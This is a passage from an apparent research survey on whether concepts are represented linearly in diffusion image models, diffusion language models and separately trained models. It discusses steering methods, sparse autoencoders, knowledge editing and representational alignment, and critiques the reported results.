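Knowing which blocks carry a concept doesn't tell us whether they represent it as a direction. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that question, with a method for finding where a concept appears in a picture. The method gives FLUX extra text tokens, such as "cat" and "sky". In each joint attention layer, these tokens can attend to the image patches and to one another, but the patches can't attend to the extra tokens, so adding them doesn't change the picture.

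The layer produces an output vector $o_p$ for each patch and $o_c$ for each concept. The dot product $\langle o_p, o_c\rangle$ measures how well the patch matches the concept. A normal cross-attention map instead compares queries with keys, the vectors that determine how strongly one token attends to another.

The table shows how closely the resulting maps matched outlines drawn by people. The score is the average intersection over union, in percent.

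| Method | Single objects, ImageNet | Single objects, PascalVOC | Several objects, PascalVOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Cross-attention, FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The cross-attention maps from FLUX were no better than those from SDXL's U-Net on single objects. The improvement came from reading a different activation in the same transformer. But the method depends on joint attention to update the text vectors as they pass through the network, which a U-Net doesn't do.

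Within one image, this is a linear readout, since the same concept vector scores every patch. But the concept tokens attend to the image, so the vector can change from one image to the next. When Helbling and colleagues blocked that attention, the ImageNet score fell from 71.0 to 34.9, so a vector based on the words alone located objects poorly. A probe trained on many images might still find a fixed direction that works. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found one for depth in a U-Net, which is stronger evidence for a direction shared between images.

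The maps were most accurate when the picture was about halfway to pure noise. Linear probes for an image's class also tend to work best at intermediate noise, so this pattern appears in both architectures. Later layers gave better maps than earlier ones, and averaging several layers gave the best maps.

### Massive activations

Transformers also have a few channels (coordinates of the activation vector) with values far larger than the rest, which could make concepts easy to locate. Researchers first described these massive activations in language models and image classifiers. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) studied them in five diffusion transformers, including three versions of FLUX. They ranked the channels in each layer by the absolute value of their mean activation over all tokens.

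Zeroing the top channels ruined the images, while zeroing an equal number of low-ranked channels had little effect. This shows that the network needs the top channels, but not that they represent concepts. If a channel always has a value near 1,000, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and zeroing it would cause damage whatever the prompt. Replacing each channel with its average value would be a fairer test.

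In a second experiment, Turri and colleagues used the top 12 channels in FLUX.2-klein to divide the patches into two groups. At the best layer, one group overlapped with the picture's main subject by about 0.5 (intersection over union). The 12 lowest-ranked channels scored about 0.2, and randomly chosen channels scored somewhere in between. The largest channels therefore carry some rough information about layout.

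In the third experiment, they generated two pictures from the same noise with different prompts and copied the top channels in the main subject's region from one run into the other. The result combined elements of both pictures, with the best balance when they used the middle layers. The best number of channels was 1,024 in four of the models and 512 in SANA. 1,024 is a third of the 3,072 channels in FLUX.1, which is a large share.

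The choice of region also mattered. In FLUX.1-schnell, a score for resemblance to both pictures fell from 20.1 to 3.0 when the researchers copied the channels everywhere instead of only within the region. The main comparison doesn't include copying 1,024 random channels within the same region, so it is unclear how much the size of the activations contributes.

However, *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the size of the very largest channels depends mainly on the denoising step, and that the text has a negligible effect. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) counts a channel only if its peak is more than 50 times the average peak, which is much stricter than taking the top 1,024. The values of a few extreme channels might depend mostly on the noise level, while the wider group carries the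 prompt's content.

### Steering without a narrow middle layer

With no obvious layer to steer, researchers turned to the places where text and image meet. Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, edit the outputs of FLUX's joint attention layers. Let $l(x, c)$ be a layer's output for the image patches $x$ with prompt $c$. To add glasses, they compute the output twice more, with the edit text $c_e$ ("eyeglasses") and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. They subtract the edit output's projection onto the empty-prompt output, as Haas and colleagues did to separate two directions in h-space, and add what is left, $l'$:

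$$l(x, c) \to l(x, c) + \lambda\, l'.$$

An optional mask limits the edit to patches that respond strongly to the edit text. A separate edit to the vector that summarizes the whole prompt changes the overall style.

The vector that FluxSpace adds depends on the picture, the layer and the denoising step. The method is therefore closer to concept algebra, which recomputes its direction at every step, than to a single smile vector that works on every face. Dalva and colleagues assume that attention outputs are linear and show that edits based on this assumption work. They present series of pictures with increasing $\lambda$, but don't measure whether the effect is proportional to $\lambda$.

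In a study with 50 participants, FluxSpace scored 4.19 out of 5 for making the requested change while preserving the face, compared with 3.34 for the best of four rival methods. When adding glasses, FluxSpace scored higher than LEDITS++, a method for SDXL, on automatic measures of similarity to the original picture (0.94 compared with 0.86) but lower on how well the result matched the edit text (0.32 compared with 0.37). Some of FluxSpace's advantage with participants may therefore come from making gentler edits.

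*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) again uses vectors computed in advance. The method generates pictures from pairs of prompts such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". For every cross-attention layer and denoising step, it averages the outputs over patches and prompts, subtracts one average from the other and scales the difference to length 1. This is the usual recipe for steering vectors in language models, except that each denoising step has its own vector.

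To remove a concept, they subtract its vector $s$ from the layer's output $a$ at each patch, by an amount that depends on how much of the concept is there:

$$a \to a - \beta\,\max\big(\langle s, a\rangle,\, 0\big)\, s .$$

With $\beta = 1$, this removes the whole component along $s$ when that component is positive and otherwise changes nothing. The same direction is therefore used both to detect the concept and to remove it. In SDXL, the dot products with a "Snoopy" vector were high in the patches that showed Snoopy and low throughout pictures of Pikachu or a dog. This is only one set of examples, but it shows how a fixed direction can have a selective effect.

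CASteer works on two U-Nets, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, and on a transformer, SANA, all of which have cross-attention layers. CASteer's vectors carry over between prompts, so they are better evidence for a shared direction than FluxSpace is. But each denoising step has its own vector, so the results don't show whether a direction is stable across steps. The same is true of *EquiSteer* (2026), which uses CASteer's vectors to reduce social bias in generated pictures, and of *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), which takes its vectors from the weights of linear probes.

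*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses more restricted vectors, which vary only with the block, the range of denoising steps, the token type (image or text) and whether the model is running with or without the prompt. They are the same for every prompt, random seed and token of a given type. They can also be used unchanged at a different image resolution, because they don't depend on the number of patches.

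### One method for language and image models

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison by applying the same method to both kinds of model. The method is motivated by a weakness of ordinary steering, which adds a constant vector to activations. This moves the average activation to the right place but ignores differences in spread, so it can push some activations outside their normal range.

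Their method, activation transport, treats each number in the activation separately. It collects the number's values for two sets of inputs, such as toxic and non-toxic sentences, sorts both lists and fits a straight line from one to the other:

$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta .$$

Suppose a number averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2 for toxic text, and 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for other text. Ordinary steering subtracts 2, so a value of 6 becomes 4, which is four standard deviations above the average for other text. For normally distributed values, transport uses $\omega = 0.5$ and $\beta = -1$, so 6 becomes 2, which is two standard deviations above the average for other text, just as 6 was two above the average for toxic text.

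A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 blends the old and new values:

$$a \to (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a).$$

With $\omega = 1$, this is the same as adding a fixed vector, so Rodríguez and colleagues could compare the two directly. They fitted the layers in order so that each layer's map accounted for the changes made in earlier layers. When removing a concept, they changed only values within the range seen in the examples.

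They tested Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B on toxic language and on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. The table also includes steering with the weights of a linear probe. Lower toxicity scores and higher truthfulness scores are better.

| Model and test | No steering | Probe vector | Constant shift | Linear transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, toxic outputs | 4.17% | 0.74% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
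| Llama3-8B, toxic outputs | 5.80% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Gemma2-2B, truthful answers | 21.1% | 24.5% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Llama3-8B, truthful answers | 25.5% | 30.1% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

The constant shift did almost as well as linear transport, so a fixed vector at each layer accounts for most of the effect. Both methods worked better than using the probe's weights, as differences between averages had in earlier work on truthfulness. Using linear transport to reduce toxicity slightly lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53.1% to 51.3%.

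Transport's clearer advantage was that its strength was easier to choose. When the researchers made Gemma write about seven concepts, transport worked best at about $\lambda = 1$, its intended full strength, and 87% of the sentences contained the concept. The constant shift worked best at about 2.5 and the probe vector at about 5, values that a user would have to find by trial and error.

For images, they used a four-step version of SDXL's U-Net and the transformer FLUX.1-schnell. They learned six styles, including anime, cyberpunk and watercolour, from 2,048 captions with and without words for the style, and tested the maps on 512 new captions. In SDXL, the share of pictures that CLIP classified as having the style rose from about 12% to about 95%, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. The effect was strongest at $\lambda = 1$ in both image models,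 as in Gemma. The probe vector could also add styles, but it tended to exaggerate them and distort the content. Its best strength differed between the models, at 2 in SDXL and 1 in FLUX.

A second test used prompts that ask for something to be absent, such as a pink elephant, which image models often draw anyway. Transport removed pink elephants, white bears and gorillas from both models' images while keeping most of the rest of the picture. The probe vector removed them only at strengths that also destroyed the other content.

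These results are the best evidence that one linear recipe works in language models, U-Nets and transformers. They are weaker evidence for a single concept direction, because the method changes many layers and can rescale every number in them. Both image models also need only a few denoising steps, and models that need more might be harder to steer. The results also don't cover concepts with a natural order, such as ages or dates, for which moving in a straight line can fail.

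### What the findings depend on

| Finding | Depends on |
|---|---|
| The middle layer is the best place to add a vector | A narrow middle, and even then only in some U-Nets |
| One text-encoder layer controls every attribute | A single CLIP encoder |
| Editing one token's mapping removes a concept | An encoder that gathers a name's meaning in its last token |
| CASteer's vectors | Separate cross-attention layers |
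| ConceptAttention and FluxSpace | Joint attention |
| Changing the prompt in a few layers removes a concept | None of these, but the layers differ between models |
| Differences between averages, or linear maps, steer the output | None of these so far |

Some differences between U-Net and transformer models may come from the text encoder. FLUX relies heavily on T5, so if quick edits to one token's mapping fail in FLUX, the cause could be the same as in DeepFloyd, a U-Net model that also uses T5. Someone who compared only Stable Diffusion 1.5 with FLUX would probably attribute the failure to the transformer.

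Steering methods also depend on cross-attention or joint attention partly because of design choices. CASteer uses cross-attention outputs, but a similar difference of averages might work on the joint attention outputs in FLUX. Activation transport supports this guess, since it steers FLUX through other layers. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train a U-Net and a transformer on the same images with the same text encoder and loss, then run the same tests on both.

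## Diffusion language models, 2025 to 2026

Diffusion language models allow a more controlled comparison with ordinary language models than image models do. They are also transformers that learn from text, but they fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

In a masked diffusion model, the most common kind, the noise consists of missing words. During training, the computer picks a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token of a text $x_0$ with probability $t$, and asks the network to recover the hidden tokens from the partly masked text $x_t$. The loss is

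$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_t}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\Big],$$

where the factor $1/t$ makes up for the small number of hidden tokens at low masking rates. To write a text, the model starts with every position masked and predicts all the tokens at once. It keeps some of them, often those with the highest probability, masks the rest again and repeats.

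Masked diffusion models differ from left-to-right language models in their attention pattern as well as their training objective. In a left-to-right model, a token can attend only to earlier tokens. Masked diffusion models drop this restriction, so a difference between the two kinds of model may come from the attention pattern rather than the objective.

### Two pairs of models

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, from random weights on 2.3 trillion tokens. Researchers usually compare it with LLaMA-3-8B, which is similar in size but was trained on 15 trillion tokens of different text. The two models also differ in their tokenizers, attention heads and the width of their feed-forward layers.

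In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, and continued training with masked text. They used 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen. To preserve what Qwen had learned, they still used the activation at each position to predict the token at the next.

Dream and Qwen therefore share an architecture, but any linear structure in Dream may be left over from Qwen. No part of LLaDA comes from a left-to-right model, but it differs from LLaMA in more than its training objective. Findings that hold in both pairs are the most convincing. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters, but the experiments below used models with at most 8 billion.

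### Sparse autoencoders in both kinds of model

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained top-k autoencoders with about 16,000 features on all four models. It covered six layers and six levels of sparsity for each model, using 150 million tokens from the same text collection. For the diffusion models, it trained separate autoencoders on masked and unmasked positions.

Many of the features in Dream were easy to name. A language model described each feature from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of several new passages would activate it. Its predictions were 100% correct for a feature that responded to the letters "ht" and 93% for one about the Internet of Things, but only 29% for one that supposedly responded to the letter "e".

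The researchers also replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the change in the model's loss. In the left-to-right models, this usually raised the loss, as expected when information is lost. In early layers of Dream and LLaDA, the replacement could lower the loss when few features were active. Inheritance from Qwen can't explain this, because the effect is weak or absent in Qwen and also appears in LLaDA.

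A lower loss doesn't mean that the dictionary is more faithful, because a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. In LLaDA, the change in loss generally moved toward zero as more features became active. The sparse reconstructions must have altered the activations in a way that lowered the loss. Perhaps they removed variation that interferes with filling in masked words, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

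### Steering scores for Dream and Qwen

Wang and colleagues compared steering by adding individual feature directions while the models continued neutral openings such as "Once upon a time". They measured the increase in the feature's concept, $C$, and the relative fall in perplexity, $P$, and combined them into an overall score, $S = C + 0.3P$. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability, so a fall usually means more fluent writing. The table gives results with 80 active features. For Dream, it uses the dictionary with the higher overall score.

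| Layer | Qwen, concept | Dream, concept | Qwen, overall | Dream, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Up to layer 14, steering changed the concept about equally in Dream and Qwen. Dream has higher overall scores in the first three rows because steering damaged its fluency less, and Qwen did better at layer 14. Steering had more effect on the concept in Dream only in the deepest layers. The other pair showed a similar difference at layer 26, where the best overall score was 0.20 for LLaDA and 0.04 for LLaMA.

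The interventions differed in size. Each model wrote 30 tokens. Dream took 30 denoising steps, with the vector added at every position in every step, which makes 900 additions to the new tokens. If the vector was added once as Qwen wrote each token, Qwen received 30. Both models were tested over the same range of strengths, but this doesn't equalise the total change to the activations.

Repetition can also help a vector added near the end of the network, which has little chance to affect other positions within the same pass. In Dream, any word the vector produces becomes context for every remaining gap in the next pass, whereas a word in Qwen can influence only the words after it.

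Steering at more steps didn't always produce more of the concept, though. In a single example with a feature for upper and lower bounds, Dream mentioned bounds repeatedly with 10 denoising steps but only briefly with 50. A better test would vary the number of steered steps while keeping the total fixed. Dream's and Qwen's dictionaries also contain different features, so their scores average over different concepts. The comparison shows that feature directions can steer diffusion language models, but not that these models represent concepts more linearly than Qwen does.

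### How much Dream inherited from Qwen

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much each layer changes the direction of the activations. In roughly the first 13 of LLaDA's 32 layers, the cosine similarity between the activations of consecutive layers was above 0.95. Neither Qwen nor Dream had a similar run of layers, and Dream's pattern closely followed Qwen's.

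They then skipped the layers that changed the activations least, never two in a row, and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming tasks. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained, averaged over the four tests.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA, instruction-tuned | Dream, base | Dream, instruction-tuned | Qwen, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
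| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion training partly reorganised Dream, because removing four or six layers harmed the base version of Dream less than it harmed Qwen. But the Qwen model was instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). The instruction-tuned Dream did no better than Qwen, and it did worse with four layers removed. The evidence for inheritance is therefore stronger than the evidence for reorganisation.

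LLaDA's tolerance is striking, but it comes from a single model that also differs from Qwen in its training data and architecture. The plateau also does not imply that a concept keeps one direction through the early layers. A cosine similarity of 0.95 still allows a turn of 18 degrees at each layer, and these turns can add up.

A more direct test of inheritance would be to insert Qwen's dictionary into Dream. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on Dream's base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as one trained on that model, except at layer 27. Feature directions can therefore persist through further training, at least when the objective stays the same.

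### Fixed directions over many denoising steps

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studied when topic, sentiment and style emerge in Dream, LLaDA and two smaller models, MDLM and SEDD. It tracked autoencoder features for each attribute as the models generated text.

The timing of feature growth during denoising varied widely. In the deepest layer examined in MDLM, topic features completed half of their growth in the first 2% of denoising steps, while sentiment features took 23%. LLaDA's topic features grew more gradually. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the process, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the model's origin as a left-to-right model.

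They therefore steered most strongly when an attribute's features were normally growing fastest. For a single attribute, they changed the strength over time but kept each layer's direction fixed, so the results also test whether a direction is stable across denoising steps.

The table compares this adaptive schedule with constant steering along the same features and with adding an ordinary difference of averages at every step. Each cell gives a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended attribute, then a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5.

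| Model | No steering | Features, constant | Features, adaptive | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34%, 2.32 | 90%, 2.06 | 89%, 2.15 | 70%, 1.34 |
| SEDD | 33%, 2.23 | 98%, 2.00 | 89%, 2.17 | 97%, 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 35%, 3.56 | 95%, 2.56 | 85%, 2.97 | 53%, 3.41 |
| Dream | 31%, 3.75 | 100%, 2.05 | 99%, 2.21 | 96%, 2.96 |

A fixed direction from the autoencoder could control all four models, even though the attributes formed at different times. The adaptive schedule made the text more fluent, but it also reduced control in SEDD and LLaDA. When Zhou and colleagues compared settings with equal control, the adaptive schedule produced better text in 82% of cases.

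In Dream, the difference of averages gave nearly as much control as the features and noticeably better text, so a sparse dictionary wasn't necessary. In LLaDA, the same method often failed. It also worked in SEDD, which, unlike Dream, did not begin as a left-to-right model, so the method doesn't require that origin. According to *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026), Shnaidman and colleagues also used contrasting prompts successfully, finding a small set of directions that control whether a diffusion language model refuses a request.

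Steering several attributes at once was harder. For combinations of two or three, the adaptive method reached an average confidence of 96% in Dream, but fluency fell from 3.75 to 1.34. The features selected for different attributes hardly overlapped, yet steering one attribute still affected others. In MDLM, constant steering shifted attributes meant to stay the same by up to 57 percentage points, compared with up to 33 for the adaptive schedule.

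A direction can keep its effect while the features at a position change. Wang and colleagues tracked features in Dream as it solved mathematics problems. When Dream filled in the positions with the highest confidence first, the active features at masked positions shifted early and then settled. In deep layers, the active features at a position kept changing after its word was fixed. The strongest feature at each position mostly stayed the same from one step to the next.

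### The same location for facts, but a less stable key

Methods for editing facts in language models make the same kind of linear edit that Basu and colleagues made to Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They change the output matrix of a per-token network so that the key, which is the vector for a subject such as "Lionel Messi", produces a new output, for example one that encodes a different team.

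Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested this on both pairs. In all four models, causal tracing and editing pointed to the same region, the per-token networks in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject. The tracing effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts the models recalled with equal confidence.

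Edits worked well for one-token answers, but less well for longer answers in the diffusion models. Dream may fill in one word of "Inter Miami" while the other is still masked, but the researchers had fitted the edit only with both words masked. Fitting it on partly filled answers as well restored much of the performance. A linear edit may therefore stop working as the model fills in more of the text.

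Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that the key, which is the subject's activation, also varies with the wording of the question. In a left-to-right model, the activation for "Lionel Messi" can't depend on the words that follow. In LLaDA, the first attention layer mixes the question's wording into the subject's activation, and attention from the subject to those words accounted for 84% of that layer's effect. Dream behaved similarly, so it did not inherit this property from Qwen.

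A paraphrase can therefore produce a different key for the same fact, so Guo and colleagues averaged keys over versions of a statement with different words masked. They also added a second edit for questions that start from the answer. Accuracy on these reversed questions rose from 22% to 63% in LLaDA and from 20% to 84% in Dream. Linear edits still worked, but they had to cover a range of activations instead of a single point.

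Researchers have not fully settled where diffusion language models store facts. *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) reports that the residual stream, rather than a single early per-token network, carries facts, and that these facts become recoverable partway through denoising. Guo and colleagues likewise found that no single per-token network had much effect in LLaDA, although the first attention layer and the next eight per-token networks together recovered 94% of the lost probability.

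### Which assumptions survive a change of objective

Comparing MDLM and SEDD comes closest to isolating the effect of the training loss, because the two models share an architecture and training data. SEDD uses a different loss, score entropy, and spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many features as MDLM. The two models' features were nearly orthogonal, with an average similarity of 0.08, though part of this may come from training the autoencoders separately. Steering with a simple difference of averages worked well on SEDD but seriously damaged MDLM's text. The loss alone can therefore affect how concentrated a concept is and how well steering with one simple vector works.

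The weak linear hypothesis holds in masked diffusion models as well as in next-word predictors, and sparse dictionaries are useful in both. Both findings hold in LLaDA, so inheritance from a next-word predictor can't be the only explanation. They are less informative about the proof by Jiang and colleagues, because LLaDA and Dream still learn to predict words with a softmax and cross-entropy. SEDD is trained with a different loss and can still be steered with a simple vector, which suggests that linear steering doesn't require the cross-entropy loss used in the proof.

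The stronger assumptions hold only in part. One direction can work throughout denoising, but its best strength depends on the step. The effects of combined vectors do not add exactly, and a vector fitted to one wording may not work for another. None of these experiments shows that doubling a vector doubles its effect.

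## Whether separately trained models share linear structure, 2023 to 2026

Linear structure could be universal in two senses. Every model might represent concepts as directions, or different models might represent them along matching directions. The first can be true without the second. For example, the directions for "smiling" and "older" might be orthogonal in one model and overlap in another. No rotation could then turn one pair into the other, although a general linear map could.

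Some map is always necessary, because the coordinates of an activation space are arbitrary. If a matrix $W$ takes the activations $a$ of one model to the activations $b$ of another, then any linear probe $w$ for the second model also works on the first:

$$w^\top b \approx w^\top W a = (W^\top w)^\top a.$$

Good probes for smiling in both models don't show that such a map exists for everything else the models represent.

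### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training objectives and kinds of data differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and captions are different shadows of the same world.

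To compare models with different coordinates, Huh and colleagues looked at which inputs lie close together. Given $n$ captioned pictures, they found the $k$ nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision model and of its caption in a language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

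Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed better across a range of tasks had representations more similar to one another. On pictures and captions from Wikipedia, better language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models. But the score for this overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

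If two models give inputs the same nearest neighbours, that is weak evidence that the models share directions. If the models had equal width and the dot product between the vectors for every pair of inputs were the same in both, a rotation or reflection would map one model's vectors onto the other's. Neighbour lists depend only on which dot products are largest, so they can match even if no single linear map fits.

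Huh and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for convergence. It applies to contrastive models, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. Under idealised conditions, the best such model gives observations $a$ and $b$ vectors that satisfy

$$f(a)^\top f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one caption, the probabilities on the right would be the same for pictures and captions, and so would the dot products. Real captions leave out much of what a picture contains. Diffusion models also learn from a different loss, so the argument doesn't cover them.

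### Coarse agreement between images and text

Later work disputes how much of the reported convergence is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two sources of inflated scores. On measures that use all the pairwise similarities, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), even unrelated random vectors score above zero, and the score grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually report the score for the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from, which raises the best score by chance.

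To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and measured how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was measured by CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

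The neighbours found by vision models and language models may match only roughly. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection searched for neighbours from 1,024 pictures to 15 million. With ten neighbours per picture, the alignment between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

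When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of neighbours, about ten in a collection of 1,024 pictures, alignment between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. The vision and language models may agree on broad categories but differ within them. For example, both may place cars near other cars, while the vision model groups them by pose and the language model by make. Longer captions improved alignment only up to 100 to 250 words.

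Koepke and colleagues also found that alignment levels off for recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the upward trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both papers report much weaker alignment between image models and text models than between models of the same kind.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) proved in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that a linear map can take a set of concept vectors in one model exactly onto the corresponding vectors in another if and only if every linear relation among the first set also holds among the second. For example, if zebra equals horse plus stripes in the first model, the same must be true in the second for such a map to exist.

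Gideoni and colleagues then tested 15,455 analogies, using averages of several photographs per concept for the vision models. The correct answer was among the ten nearest concepts over 75% of the time in every text embedding model but under 45% in every vision model. They concluded that no linear map preserves the concepts.

That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem concerns exact relations and the analogies hold only approximately. If a model has more dimensions than there are concepts, the concept vectors can be linearly independent. In that case, they have no exact relations to preserve, and a linear map that fits every concept always exists. A better test is whether a map fitted to some concepts works on others. The analogies also include many countries and cities, which a few photographs represent poorly.

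*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models approximately match up to a rotation. This match could still be too coarse to preserve finer distinctions.

### A linear explanation of alignment

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, argue that models align because they represent the same objects as sums of the same attributes. They write a model's vector for an object $X$ as

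$$f(X) = A\,\big(z(X) \odot m(X)\big) + \eta.$$

Here $z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones marking which attributes the object has, $m(X)$ gives their strengths, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the attribute directions, and $\eta$ is error from limited training data. Only $z(X)$ must be the same in every model.

If the directions are nearly orthogonal, the similarity of two objects depends mainly on the attributes they share. For example, if every object has ten equally strong attributes and a vector of length 1, two objects that share six attributes have a similarity of about 0.6, whichever directions the model uses. Differences in attribute strength distort the larger distances, which would explain why neighbours match better than the overall geometry. Since attributes can outnumber dimensions, a single linear map between two such models might fit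 only approximately.

Bangachev and colleagues collected 30 representations from text encoders, image encoders, models trained on image-caption pairs, and language models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each and compared nearest neighbours across representations before and after encoding. The sparse features usually aligned better than the original vectors, especially between images and text. When they paired the features of two models as closely as possible, the correlation was also far higher than with shuffled data.

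The improvement might not come from linear attributes, because a sparse autoencoder also discards detail. Koepke and colleagues found that discarding detail can raise agreement even without a dictionary. When they kept only the three leading dimensions of an image model's and a language model's vectors, the correlation between the two models' distances rose from 0.55 to 0.75. A fair control for the sparse features would be an equally lossy reconstruction without sparsity.

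Two other results fit the theory. Subtracting each model's average vector increased alignment for every pair of models. Alignment between language models and text encoders was higher for common words than for rare ones; Merullo and colleagues had similarly found that relations common in the training data are more linear. A regression on $1/\sqrt{\text{frequency}}$ fitted the alignment well, as expected if the error shrinks with the number of examples.

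The study includes generative language models but no diffusion models. Its closest image models to diffusion models are masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of a picture. These aligned unusually poorly with other models in Huh and colleagues' experiments, but in this study the sparse features removed most of that gap. This makes it plausible that the explanation extends to networks trained to reconstruct images, but the study doesn't test a denoiser or the effect of noise level.

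Another approach is to train one autoencoder on several models together. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a system that converts the activations of any one of several vision models into a single list of concept strengths, then uses that list to reconstruct the activations of all the models. The shared concepts it found ranged from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. But the training rewards a shared list, so some sharing is inevitable. A better test would be how much worse the reconstructions are than those from a separate autoencoder for each model.

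### Stitching and matching diffusion models

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher runs the first layers of one model, passes the result through a small trained linear layer, and feeds it to the remaining layers of a second model. Huh and colleagues describe an early example from 2015, when Lenc and Vedaldi connected a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Success shows that a linear map can supply what the second model needs for the task, but not that the two models represent everything in the same way.

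In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) fitted linear maps between the latent vectors of five image generators, including a diffusion model, trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The other models' decoders gave good reconstructions from the mapped vectors of two models: a normalizing flow, which turns an image into Gaussian numbers by invertible steps, and a VQVAE, which compresses it into a grid of codes. The diffusion model's vectors did barely better than random ones.

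This failure is weak evidence about the diffusion network itself, because Badrinath and colleagues used the image with a large amount of random noise added as the model's latent vector, and the noise hid most of the content. They didn't test h-space, but suggest it as a next step.

There is much stronger evidence that separately trained diffusion models generate similar images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same starting noise to models trained separately on the same data and used a deterministic sampler. The images were often nearly identical, even when one model was a U-Net and the other a transformer. Two older kinds of generator, GANs and variational autoencoders, did not behave this way.

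Separately trained models produced matching images both when they had memorized a small dataset and when they had learned to generalize from a large one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the match to the score, which is the same for any model that learns the same distribution. The concept subspaces that Wang and colleagues derived from the score would then be the same too. But two networks can compute the same score with different activations, so matching images don't imply that the networks represent concepts along the same internal directions.

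### The Universal Normal Embedding

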